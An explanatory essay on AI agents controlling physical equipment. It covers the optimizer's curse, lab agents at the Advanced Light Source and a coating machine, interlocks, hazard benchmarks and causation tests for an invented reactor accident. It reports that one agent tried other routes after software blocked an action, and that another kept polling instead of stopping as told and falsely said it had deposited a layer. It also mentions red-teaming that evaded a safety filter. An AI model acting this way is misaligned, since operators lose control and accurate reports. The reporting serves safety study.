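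Form II resembles the fictional ice-nine only to a limited extent. It can convert only ritonavir, and Bauer, Spanton and colleagues (2001) found in *Ritonavir* that even with seed crystals present, it is unlikely to form unless the solution is highly supersaturated, meaning it holds far more of the drug than can stably remain dissolved. They attribute its sudden appearance to the presence of a breakdown product of the drug in such a solution, which probably gave the first crystals a surface to grow on. Abbott's chemists had assumed that a form they could not produce did not exist, but Form II needed only an unlikely combination of conditions.

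Researchers have continued to find new forms. Improved Pharma's *Publication of Crystal Structure of Ritonavir Form IV* (2026) announced the structure of a fourth.

### Why a search finds its model's mistakes

T2's chemist tried about 110 batches by hand. An AI system can compare thousands of recipes in the time it takes to run one, because it can fit a model to past experiments and use it to predict how untried recipes will turn out. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes the case where no new experiments are possible during the search. The system fits a model to existing data, then looks for the candidates that the model predicts will do best.

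The trouble is that a recipe can come top because it is good or because the model overrates it. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design aircraft wings, sets out the argument. Write the predicted score of candidate i as

sᵢ = yᵢ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is its true score and εᵢ is the model's error. Even if the errors average zero across all candidates, the candidate with the highest sᵢ will tend to have a positive error, because a positive error helped it to win. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

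Suppose a chemical company considers 1,000 recipes and all of them really have a yield of 70 percent. The model's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The average of the largest of n such errors is

σ ∫ x n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ is the area under it to the left of x. For 1,000 recipes this comes to about 3.2σ. If σ is 2 percentage points, the model will typically promise a yield of about 76.5 percent from its favourite recipe, and the plant will get 70.

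| Recipes compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

The example is extreme because the recipes are equally good, so only error determines which one wins. If the true yields vary as widely as the errors do, the winner out of 1,000 is overrated by about 2.3σ. In the table, the overrating less than doubles as the number of recipes rises from a hundred to a million.

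The curse can cause danger as well as disappointing yields because a model's errors are larger for some recipes than for others. Suppose that for 990 of the 1,000 recipes the errors have standard deviation σ, but the other ten involve conditions for which the model has little data, and there the standard deviation is 3σ. Although those ten are only 1 percent of the list, one of them will rank first about 78 percent of the time, because a recipe needs a large error to rank first and large errors are much more likely among those ten. The search therefore usually selects a recipe whose chemistry the model predicts poorly, and a model that is wrong about the yield may be just as wrong about how much heat the recipe produces.

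The conditions that look most promising are often unfamiliar ones. Raising the temperature or the concentration commonly raises the yield until another reaction takes over, and engineers tend to stop testing before that happens. If yield was still rising at the highest temperature tested, the model will probably predict that it keeps rising a little beyond that point. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies this as the key difficulty for such searches: existing data may cover the best region poorly, and the search can move into areas where the model is unreliable. In the invented pilot plant, the temperature that bursts the vessel is a small step beyond the tested range.

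*WingBench* adds that the same selection favours designs that will fail in a way the model cannot detect. If a model predicts yield but contains no information about decomposition, it will rank a recipe that is close to decomposing above a safer one with a slightly lower yield.

Human chemists are prone to the same error. T2's owner was also looking for the highest yield and had no data above 193 °C. An automated search differs mainly in that it will more readily propose conditions no chemist has tried, and fewer people may look at a proposal before equipment carries it out.

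### Designs that nobody can explain

A search that tests every candidate on real hardware, and so needs no predictive model, can also surprise its designers. In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit, on a reconfigurable chip, that could tell a low tone from a high one. The algorithm began with random configurations, tested each one on the chip, and repeatedly copied, mixed and altered the best. After thousands of generations, the circuit could distinguish the tones using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the timing signal that most digital circuits rely on.

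Some of those cells had no apparent connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They probably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or stray electromagnetic fields, effects that engineers normally design chips to avoid. The circuit also performed worse on a different part of the same chip or outside a narrow temperature range.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits was a radio. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. This circuit passed the experimenters' test without generating a regular signal itself.

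These circuits exploited physical effects that the experimenters had not thought about and that the score did not penalise. The experiments used no model, so the surprise could not have come from a modelling error. Running experiments on real equipment therefore prevents surprises caused by modelling errors, but not those caused by overlooked physical effects.

More recent designs have also puzzled experts. In 2025, the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published dozens of computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, including some they could not at first explain. The designs performed well in simulation, but nobody has built them. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has used deep learning to lay out components of wireless chips in shapes that look random. Sengupta has said people cannot really understand the shapes, although the chips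 work.

None of these devices stores enough energy to hurt anyone, and a design can be hard to understand without being dangerous. But engineers who don't understand a design know only how it behaved in the conditions they tested. If they understand why a reactor recipe works, they can often work out what will happen when the cooling fails.

### How far caution helps

A well-designed search should account for uncertainty in its predictions. Some models estimate this uncertainty for each prediction, so a system can rank recipes more cautiously by subtracting some multiple of it from the predicted yield. In the example with ten poorly understood recipes, subtracting two standard deviations reduces the chance that one of the ten ranks first from about 78 percent to about 8 percent.

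That is a large improvement, but it depends on the model's uncertainty estimates reflecting that it is three times less reliable for those ten. If the estimated errors are equally large everywhere, subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and the figure is still 78 percent. T2 shows how this could happen. Estimates of uncertainty usually grow with distance from the data, and 199 °C is not far from 193 °C. A model trained on the owner's test batches could easily have estimated low uncertainty at the temperature where the solvent began to react.

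Checking the model against data it did not learn from has a subtler limit. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a paper on choosing who or what receives a limited resource, examines a procedure that repeats the selection on one part of the data and evaluates it on another. This gives a fairer picture of how well the selection method performs, but not of the value of the particular choice it has made, such as the one recipe a plant owner will use.

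Small-scale tests help more, because they can reveal a runaway reaction if they are designed to provoke one. The one-litre tests at T2 measured yield in a vessel that lost heat easily, so they could not show what would happen in a vessel that retained more heat. The board's test cells were also small, but they revealed the danger because the laboratory sealed them and let the temperature climb.

A search can also proceed in small steps, with a check for heat or pressure before each one. This works well when a problem builds gradually. It would have helped less with ritonavir, because there was no warning before the first crystals of Form II appeared, and a single crystal was enough to spoil a batch.

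Automation can also help with that kind of surprise. In *Elucidation of crystal form diversity of the HIV protease inhibitor ritonavir*, Morissette, Soukasene and colleagues (2003) used automated equipment to crystallise the drug under many conditions. They found five forms, three of them new, whereas Abbott's earlier search had found one. Morissette and colleagues were looking for unknown forms, but a search scored only on yield offers no incentive to look for anything that could go wrong.

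## What AI systems can do to the physical world today

Language-model agents now control magnets, motors and vacuum equipment in working laboratories. Most published accounts of them concern scientific instruments, where a bad command is more likely to waste a day than to hurt anyone. Older kinds of AI have controlled more hazardous equipment, including part of a chemical plant. The damage an AI system could do depends mainly on the energy and chemicals in the equipment, and on the safeguards between the system's commands and the machine.

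### Accelerators and beamlines

The Advanced Light Source in California is a synchrotron, a ring in which circling electrons give off X-rays. More than 40 experimental stations, called beamlines, use the X-rays to study materials. Its control system has over 230,000 variables, which are readings and settings such as a magnet's position.

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, describe an agent that runs experiments on the ring itself. In their example, a user asked in ordinary English for a test of the adjustable magnets that produce the X-rays. The agent had to look up how far the gap in each magnet had opened and closed over the past three days, then move each gap through that range and back while measuring the size of the electron beam. It found the right variables in a database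 of about 10,000 important ones, wrote the scripts and ran the scan, measuring the beam five times at each of 30 gap settings. As the physicists had expected, the beam size did not depend noticeably on whether the gap was opening or closing.

The scan took about an hour, as it would have for a person, but preparation time fell from several hours to a few minutes. Hellert and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold improvement, but they estimated the time a person would need and did not run a timed comparison.

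The system is described as autonomous, although an operator has to approve anything that changes a setting. The agent runs scripts, so one approval can cover dozens of magnet movements. A wrong magnet setting can lose the beam or damage hardware, and losing the beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour.

A second agent at the same facility works on a single beamline. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 19 May 2026 a scientist asked the agent to map a detector's signal while moving two motors. The agent, which ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, set up and started a separate program to measure ten scattered positions, fit a statistical model to the results, and then keep choosing the position where the model's predictions were least certain. Once the scan began, neither the scientist nor the language model chose where the motors went.

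Lightfall prompts for confirmation before a large motor movement, but Pandolfi and colleagues do not count this as a primary safety measure. They rely on the motor controllers, which have their own limits, and on separate radiation-protection hardware to protect people and equipment. The system is still in testing, and its developers have not yet worked out when the agent can be trusted to act unattended.

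An earlier session, on 4 May, shows why that is hard to decide. A scientist asked the agent to build a control panel for moving samples between two vacuum chambers. The agent connected one of the controls to the wrong motor without warning, and the scientist had to correct it. Later the software blocked the agent from renaming a label. The agent tried two other ways, which the software also blocked, before asking what to do. Nothing dangerous depended on the label, but a limit on a motor or a heater would need to cover every such route.

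Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory near Chicago, is considering a more cautious approach. In the memo *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) recommend that staff treat all language model output as suggestions that require human oversight and testing. They want language models to support staff, not act as autonomous agents. They also plan to use other kinds of machine learning to steer and focus the beams, so their caution is specific to language models.

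Fermilab is starting from a low level of automation. Most of its automation is at level 1 or below on a scale from 0, where a person makes every change, to 4, where the system needs hardly any human involvement. A typical example is a controller that holds a magnet at a value a person has set. The control system covers more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings, and 30,000 of these can be reached only through a type of electronics the laboratory installed over 50 years ago.

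### A coating machine

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let an agent write and start its own recipes for a machine that makes X-ray mirrors by depositing alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon in a vacuum. They asked for 30 pairs of layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick, and decided beforehand to accept an average error of up to 3 percent. The agent received each material's deposition rate from the laboratory's records and calculated how long to deposit each layer.

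In the first two mirrors the pairs were about 20 percent too thick. The agent's arithmetic was right, but the machine was now depositing carbon about 30 percent faster than the records indicated. After the researchers gave the agent the measurements, it corrected its recipe and the error fell to 2.26 percent, then to 0.79 percent on the next attempt.

A person might have made the same mistake, because anyone who reused the laboratory's earlier, human-written recipe would probably also have made mirrors that were too thick. That recipe deposited ruthenium for 31 seconds and carbon for 133 seconds, and the agent's first recipe was within half a second of both times. The researchers planned to make a mirror from a new human-written recipe for comparison, but never did.

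Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, which is a reason for caution about the results, but the paper is unusually frank about what went wrong. It lists 16 defects in the software and records around the agent. Three of them, or close relatives of them, would be alarming on a chemical reactor:

- The software accepted one form of a command to switch on a power supply, then discarded it without any record, so the supply stayed off while the agent had every reason to think it was on.
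- An abort took about 30 seconds to shut the machine down.
- When a fault paused a recipe, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a safe state for the machine to wait in.

A mixture that heated as fast as T2's did in the laboratory test would get 650 °C hotter during a 30-second shutdown.

The agent also made mistakes of its own. When the machine rejected its uploads because a person was controlling it locally, the agent kept checking whether the machine was available instead of stopping as instructed. It also reported that it had deposited part of a layer when it had deposited nothing. Neither mistake affected a recipe.

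### Which systems act alone

Whether a system is advisory depends on the whole arrangement, including the people. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of incomplete automation. In one, a robot dispenses liquids but a person selects the experiments. In the other, a program chooses the experiments but has no physical reach because a person carries them out. The review maps 28 scientific workflows, 26 of them physical, in which software has taken over some of the decisions.

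Some laboratory systems both choose experiments and carry them out. ARES, a materials system, ran experiments on growing carbon nanotubes, analysed the results and learned which conditions gave a target growth rate. A robot called Eve screened a library of compounds for possible drugs, confirmed the promising ones and used what it learned to select others. Outside the laboratory, the Mars rover Perseverance drove about 90 percent of one 32-kilometre stretch using its own navigation software.

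Other systems put a layer of checks between the AI and the instruments. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe rebuilding the software of a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan this way. A scientist or an AI agent writes a description of the experiment. The software checks it against the state of the equipment and safety rules, translates it into commands, and keeps checking while the experiment runs. Translation matters because manufacturers follow different conventions. Some centrifuges take a speed in revolutions per minute and others take the force on the sample, so a number correct in one unit could be a serious error in the other.

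Only AI systems other than language models have controlled larger equipment on their own. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that an AI controller trained in simulation had shaped the plasma in a fusion experiment by adjusting 19 magnetic coils. It issued commands 10,000 times a second, too fast for a person to approve each one.

The closest real counterpart to the invented pilot plant is a Japanese distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. In 2022, the engineering company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that an AI system had controlled the column for 35 days. The system set valves directly, but its job was to keep a familiar process steady, whereas the agent in the invented accident was searching for a higher yield, which could take it outside familiar conditions.

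### How a dangerous command is stopped

The simplest protection is a limit in the control software. The framework behind the Advanced Light Source agent lets a facility set a permitted range for each variable and list variables an agent may never change. The coating machine's software gives each agent a key that sets its level of access. The agent's key allowed it to upload and start recipes but not to command a device directly.

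Software checks can have flaws that the people who run them don't know about. Penkov and colleagues say that nobody has deliberately tried to break their checks. They contrast their system with one for controlling trapped ions, whose developers attacked their own safety filter with 1,932 hostile scripts. The filter had allowed all 631 legitimate scripts in a control set, but the attacks showed that a script could evade one of its stages.

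A hardware interlock gives stronger protection because it is separate from the software the agent uses. A relief valve or bursting disk uses no software, so an agent cannot send it a command that changes when it opens.

Simulation can catch a bad plan before it reaches the equipment. *Safe-SDL* proposes a fixed sequence: record the request, lock the equipment so that nothing else can use it, simulate the whole operation, compare the result with the limits, carry the operation out, and confirm with sensors that it worked. In its example, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a documented case but does not identify the reaction or give a date.

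*Safe-SDL* also describes a filter, called a control barrier function, that adjusts commands while the equipment is running. Engineers define a safety margin h that is positive when the equipment is safe. For the pilot plant's reactor, with its limit of 160 °C, the margin could be h = 160 − T, where T is the temperature. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. For the reactor, this works out as

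dT/dt ≤ γ(160 − T)

so the hotter the reactor, the more slowly it may heat up. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by 1 °C per minute at 150 °C, by half a degree per minute at 155 °C, and not at all at 160 °C. When the agent's command would break the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does not. In theory the temperature never passes 160 °C.

The guarantee holds only if the filter's model correctly predicts how fast the reactor heats up and the cooling is strong enough to keep the reactor within the rule. In the hypothetical accident, the decomposition releases heat that the model does not include. The filter could respond to the rising temperature by turning the heater off and the cooling on. But if the decomposition produced heat faster than the cooling removed it, no available command would satisfy the rule.

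Human approval is the remaining safeguard, but it is limited by what the approver knows. The operator at the pilot plant approved 155 °C because there was no recorded evidence that it was dangerous.

### Hazards nobody listed

An interlock protects only against hazards that someone has listed. The one at the pilot plant would have worked at 160 °C, but the decomposition started at 150 °C.

Penkov and colleagues found the same limit in practice. Three errors got past every safety check on their machine. An operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine ran a complete recipe on an empty holder because no sensor could detect that the glass was missing. The recipe that made mirrors 20 percent too thick passed validation without a warning. The third error resembles the surprises in the previous section. The laboratory had calculated its ruthenium deposition rate from layers about 1.5 nanometres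 thick. The agent used that rate for a base layer meant to be 19.7 nanometres thick, and the layer came out at about 13 nanometres.

The researchers discovered all three by measuring the finished product, which is a reasonable way to check a mirror but useless for a vessel that may burst.

Simulations share this weakness, because they contain only the behaviour somebody put into them. The coating machine's emulator had a valve that behaved differently from the real one. A simulation of T2's process that left out the reaction between sodium and solvent would have shown a safe batch.

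Sensors can also miss important information. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument identified substances by mass, so the system classified the step as successful and continued, producing a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but from that point the system's record of what was in the vessel was wrong.

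Some precautions work even if nobody has identified the hazard. A system can stop whenever its readings differ from its predictions, although this helps only if there is time to act. Limiting the quantity of material is more dependable. The University of Toronto agent described earlier ran reactions of a fifth of a millilitre, and its software did not judge whether an experiment was chemically hazardous. Such a check was hardly necessary at that scale, but omitting it would be reckless in a 9,300-litre reactor like T2's.

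### Whether AI models recognise laboratory hazards

An agent that could spot dangers might make up for gaps in the list. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They used a robot's cameras to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and graded each task on a four-point scale of danger. The lowest grade covers harmless work that a robot may do alone. The robot should stop and alert someone at the third grade, and refuse at the highest.

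The models answered 1,439 questions about the scenes, many of them multiple-choice. In a separate, harder test, they had to name the hazards in their own words, explain the risk and write a safe plan. The safety score in the table, out of 100, is the average of ten measures from this harder test.

| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score | Dangerous scenes graded correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained humans | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
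| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.6 | 39.9 | 38.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of the 25 models in the main results, but it scored more than 30 points below the humans. It underestimated the danger in about a third of the scenes in the top two danger grades, while the humans did so in about one in 18. Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-4o did equally well at multiple choice but were almost ten points apart on safety, so a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a real scene. The models also tended to overlook transparent objects, which is a serious handicap around glassware.

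The gap probably overstates how much worse the models are. Six of the ten measures compare the hazards a model lists with those the annotators listed, so a model loses marks for including a real hazard that the annotators missed. The human participants also had training in the field, while the models were given no examples to learn from. But the scoring can also favour the models. GPT-4o, used as the judge, gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100, though only 32.9 percent of them matched the experts' plans.

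Sun and colleagues published their results in March 2026, and later that year Penkov and colleagues were using two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models may well score higher. Even a perfect score would not settle the question for the pilot plant, because *LABSHIELD* can test only for hazards that its annotators recognised, and so could not have tested for a decomposition that nobody had recorded.

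LabSafety Bench, an earlier test by Yujun Zhou and colleagues, covers laboratory safety more broadly, through written questions and scenarios. The 19 models they tested are even older, and none identified more than 70 percent of the hazards correctly.

*Safe-SDL* relies on LabSafety Bench as evidence for the syntax-to-safety gap, the difference between correct form and physical safety. The gap is real, but the coating machine shows it more directly than any set of questions, because a recipe passed every check on its form and still produced the wrong result.

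*Safe-SDL* also attributes the gap to language models, which it says work by statistical patterns and have no inherent awareness of physical constraints. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. The two benchmarks show that models miss hazards, but not why. On the coating machine, the cause was an outdated record that would have misled a person too. The agent's correction also predicted the new carbon rate to within 1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of physical understanding. The case for interlocks does not depend on this explanation, since people also write correct instructions for dangerous procedures.

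### Data centres and the electricity grid

Running AI has physical effects whatever the task. Data centres now use so much electricity that they can disturb the grid when they switch off together.

On 10 July 2024, a surge protection device failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States, causing six brief faults in 82 seconds. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand then disappeared almost at once, more than the output of a typical nuclear reactor. The data centres' own protection systems, not the utility, had disconnected them. The systems counted several voltage dips within a minute and switched to backup power, and many sites stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand.

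The loss of so much demand raised frequency and voltage across the area. Grid operators had to bring the voltage back down, but there was no blackout. Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a power station, but had much less experience with losing this much demand. Each site's protection worked as designed, and the problem arose because so many sites reacted in the same way. These data centres handled all kinds of computing, so the event cannot be attributed to AI alone.

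When thousands of chips train an AI model, they calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Ordinary computing mostly does not cause this problem. At a large site, power use can swing by many megawatts within seconds. Batteries can smooth these swings, as can software that keeps the chips busy during the pauses, though the software wastes some electricity.

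### Accidents so far

AI systems have already killed people on the road. A self-driving car fits the definition of an AI agent. In March 2018, one that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Hitting a pedestrian is one of the best-known hazards of driving, so listing a hazard does not guarantee protection from it.

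Incidents in laboratories and plants are much less well documented. *Safe-SDL* says that self-driving laboratories have reported reactions overheating under conditions an AI system recommended, robots colliding, mix-ups that brought incompatible chemicals together, and lapses in biological containment. It gives no place, date or source for any of these incidents, so readers cannot tell whether anyone was hurt or whether a language model was involved.

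Hellert and colleagues, Pandolfi and colleagues, and Penkov and colleagues describe no injuries or destroyed equipment, and none of this work connects a fire or explosion at a laboratory or plant to an identified AI agent. This is weak evidence of safety, because researchers write such papers to present a new system, usually after a short period of supervised use, and a company might never publish a near miss at a private plant.

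## What it means to say that an AI system caused the event

To connect an explosion to an AI agent, an investigator has to show more than that the agent was controlling the plant at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, legal responsibility very often depends on showing that a specific action or event caused a specific harm. In the invented accident at the pilot plant, the agent raised the reactor's temperature and the vessel burst. The agent caused the burst in one sense, but other factors were causes in the same sense, and calling the agent a cause doesn't settle whether using an AI system made any difference.

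### The but-for test

An act is a *but-for cause* of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Halpern calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which covers civil claims for injury and damage. He traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748.

At the pilot plant, at least three factors pass the test.

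- *The agent's temperature change.* The company had tested the process at 140 °C, and the decomposition begins only at 150 °C. If the agent had left the temperature alone, the vessel would have survived.
- *The operator's approval.* If the operator had refused, the reactor would have stayed at 140 °C, unless the agent had asked again and someone had approved another temperature of 150 °C or more.
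- *The small vent.* A vent that released the gas as fast as it formed would have saved the vessel.

An interlock limit of 145 °C would also have prevented the accident, and so would a decision by the company to leave the yield as it was. The accident therefore has several causes under the but-for test, but the test doesn't establish who was at fault, because a factor can make a difference without anyone having done wrong.

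The causes also depend on which event needs explaining. The vent made a difference to the burst but not to the decomposition, which would have started whatever the vent's size. The vent is therefore not a cause of the decomposition, though the temperature change and the approval still are.

Applying the but-for test to a real accident can take careful physics. At T2 Laboratories, the pressure at which the relief disk opened was probably a but-for cause of the explosion, but a wider disk that opened at the same pressure probably would not have prevented it.

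### Compared with what?

"Without the temperature change" clearly means 140 °C instead of 155 °C, but "without the AI agent" is unclear until someone specifies who or what would have done the agent's job.

| In place of the agent | What happens | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to raise the yield | The reactor stays at 140 °C and survives | Whether looking for a higher yield mattered |
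| A competent engineer | The engineer might also choose 155 °C | Whether using AI mattered |
| A better agent | It might first heat a small sealed sample to 155 °C and find the decomposition | Whether this agent fell short |

A competent engineer could easily have chosen 155 °C, since nobody had recorded the decomposition and the interlock allowed the temperature. If one would have, the agent's command still burst the vessel, but the company's decision to use an AI system made no difference. The headline "AI blows up reactor" would then be misleading, because although an AI system did give the command, the headline suggests that the explosion happened because the company used AI.

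Comparing an AI with a better agent is useful only if somebody could have met the better agent's standard. An agent that knew everything would have avoided every accident, so by that standard the AI would have caused every accident at a plant it ran. Running a small sealed test is a standard somebody could have met, since such a test later revealed the dangerous reaction in T2's recipe. But a careful engineer would also have run that test, so failing to run it is not a fault specific to AI.

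Halpern argues that causal claims always depend on the choice of a model. In his approach, anyone making a causal claim must first list the relevant factors, the values each could have taken, and the equations that connect them. He illustrates this with a pollution case from the legal scholar Richard Wright (2001), in which one defendant discharges 15 units of waste and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only have discharged 15 units or none, the other 13 made no difference, because the 15 were enough to cause injury without them and the 13 were not enough alone. But if the larger polluter could have discharged just 4 units, the other 13 would then have decided whether anyone was hurt, so Halpern's definition counts them as a cause.

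People also tend to pick out what is unusual as the cause. Everyone takes the oxygen in the air for granted when a forest burns, and lawyers would normally call it a condition of the fire, not a cause. Halpern suggests ranking situations by how normal they are, based on how often they occur and on moral rules, conventions and legal standards. A seat belt may count as the cause of a death if it falls short of the legal standard, but if it meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, people blame the circumstances of the crash.

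An AI agent controlling a reactor is still unusual, so people may single it out as the cause even if the vent contributed just as much. Twenty years from now, they might take the agent for granted and ask why the vent was so small. Halpern admits that rankings of normality give whoever builds the model a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false. The agent's developer and the vent's manufacturer could each present the other's product as the abnormal factor. Still, their disagreement would be explicit, and engineering standards for vents would be relevant evidence.

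### When two causes are each enough

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump had also failed that day, at the same time as the agent's change took effect. Even at 140 °C, the mixture would have heated itself past 150 °C without cooling and burst the vessel. The agent's change would have burst it even with the pump working.

If the agent's change and the pump failure would each have burst the vessel without the other, neither is a but-for cause. The operator's approval also fails the test. If a larger vent could have prevented the burst in either case, the vent is the only one of these factors that passes, so the test excludes everything that overheated the vessel.

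The *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Wright worked it out in detail. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that factor. One such set contains the temperature change, the unstable mixture and the small vent. Without the temperature change, the other two are not enough, so the change is a cause. Another set has the pump failure in place of the temperature change, so the pump failure is also a cause.

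Halpern's main objection is that the NESS test does not define "enough". In an example of Wright's that he discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking still seem to be enough for her death, yet the poison did not kill her. Wright replies that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern agrees that this fact matters, but he does not see how it fits into the test, because someone who has drunk the poison will die whether or not they are shot first.

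Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define *actual causation* with equations instead. For the pilot plant, let A be 1 if the agent raised the temperature, P be 1 if the pump failed, and B be 1 if the vessel burst. With the small vent taken as given,

B = max(A, P)

so the vessel bursts if either A or P is 1. Changing A to 0 leaves B at 1, which is why the but-for test fails. Halpern and Pearl allow the test to be repeated in a different situation, such as one in which the pump works. With P at 0, the vessel bursts if the agent raises the temperature and survives otherwise, so the temperature change is a cause. The same reasoning with A at 0 makes the pump failure a cause. A further condition rules out situations that would make a factor look like a cause when it played no part.

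*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the definition by allowing other factors to be held only at their actual values. Because the pump did fail, the temperature change alone no longer counts as a cause. The cause is the temperature change and the pump failure together. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition.

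The simplified version deals well with cases like the poisoned tea. Suppose the pump failed five minutes before the agent's change burst the vessel, and the pump failure alone would have burst it half an hour later. The model must then include whether the loss of cooling burst the vessel, which it did not. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the agent's change, the vessel survives, so the change is a cause. If we remove the pump failure instead, the vessel still bursts when it did, so the pump failure is not a cause.

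To apply this, an investigator needs evidence that would differ depending on which cause was at work. In Halpern's example, the side on which a bullet entered the body shows who fired the fatal shot. At the plant, the evidence might be a temperature record showing that the coolant was still cold when the decomposition began.

These definitions agree more often than one would expect from the objections. Halpern (2015) proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test matches the Halpern-Pearl definition. These conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

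### Degree of responsibility

All of these tests give a yes or no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score, which they call the *degree of responsibility*:

1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the factor. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

In the case with the failed pump, the burst would depend on the agent's temperature change only if the pump were working. That is one change, so k is 1 and the temperature change scores 1/2. In the original accident, the burst already depends on the temperature change, so k is 0 and the score is 1.

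| Factor | Score in the original accident | Score with the failed pump |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's temperature change | 1 | 1/2 |
| Operator's approval | 1 | 1/2 |
| Small vent | 1 | 1 |
| Failed pump | – | 1/2 |

The scores add up to 3 in the original accident and 2.5 with the failed pump, so they cannot be shares of blame or damages. A score of 1 for the agent does not mean the operator scores 0. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins 11–0, each voter scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, all six supporters score 1.

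The formula is also partly conventional. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2ᵏ as an alternative, which also gives 1/2 for the failed pump but would give 1/4 instead of 1/3 if there were a third sufficient cause. He cites some evidence that people judge responsibility in roughly this way. But *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, cites a more recent study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgments. It also points out that the score does not work with Halpern's simplified definition, which does not allow the changes to actual facts that k counts.

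Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of the degree of responsibility, though they consider both necessary for moral judgments. They define a separate *degree of blame*, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible. Suppose the operator's approval would have a degree of responsibility of 1 if the mixture was unstable at 155 °C, and the operator thought there was a 1 in 500 chance of this. The operator's degree of blame would be 1/500. A lawyer could argue for a higher figure by claiming that the operator should have known more.

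### Probability of causation

Sometimes nobody can work out what would have happened in a particular case, and the only evidence is how often accidents happen with and without the suspected cause. Suppose that a company runs the same process at many plants. Under human control, 1 batch in 1,000 becomes a runaway reaction, and under the agent's control 4 in 1,000 do. The excess fraction is

(4 − 1) / 4 = 75%

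Three of every four runaways under the agent are in addition to those that would occur without it. If a runaway under the agent destroys a vessel and nothing else is known about it, there is a 75 percent chance that it would not have happened without the agent. This figure, called the *probability of causation*, depends on several assumptions.

- *The batches are comparable.* If managers gave the agent the more difficult recipes, some of the extra runaways would have happened anyway.
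- *The agent prevents no runaways.* If it prevented the one that would have happened and caused four new ones, the rates would be the same, but the agent would have caused every runaway. For comparable batches, 75 percent is therefore a minimum.
- *The rates are reliable.* Four runaways against one in 1,000 batches of each kind would be weak evidence. If the agent made no difference, at least four of the five would still fall on its side about 19 percent of the time.
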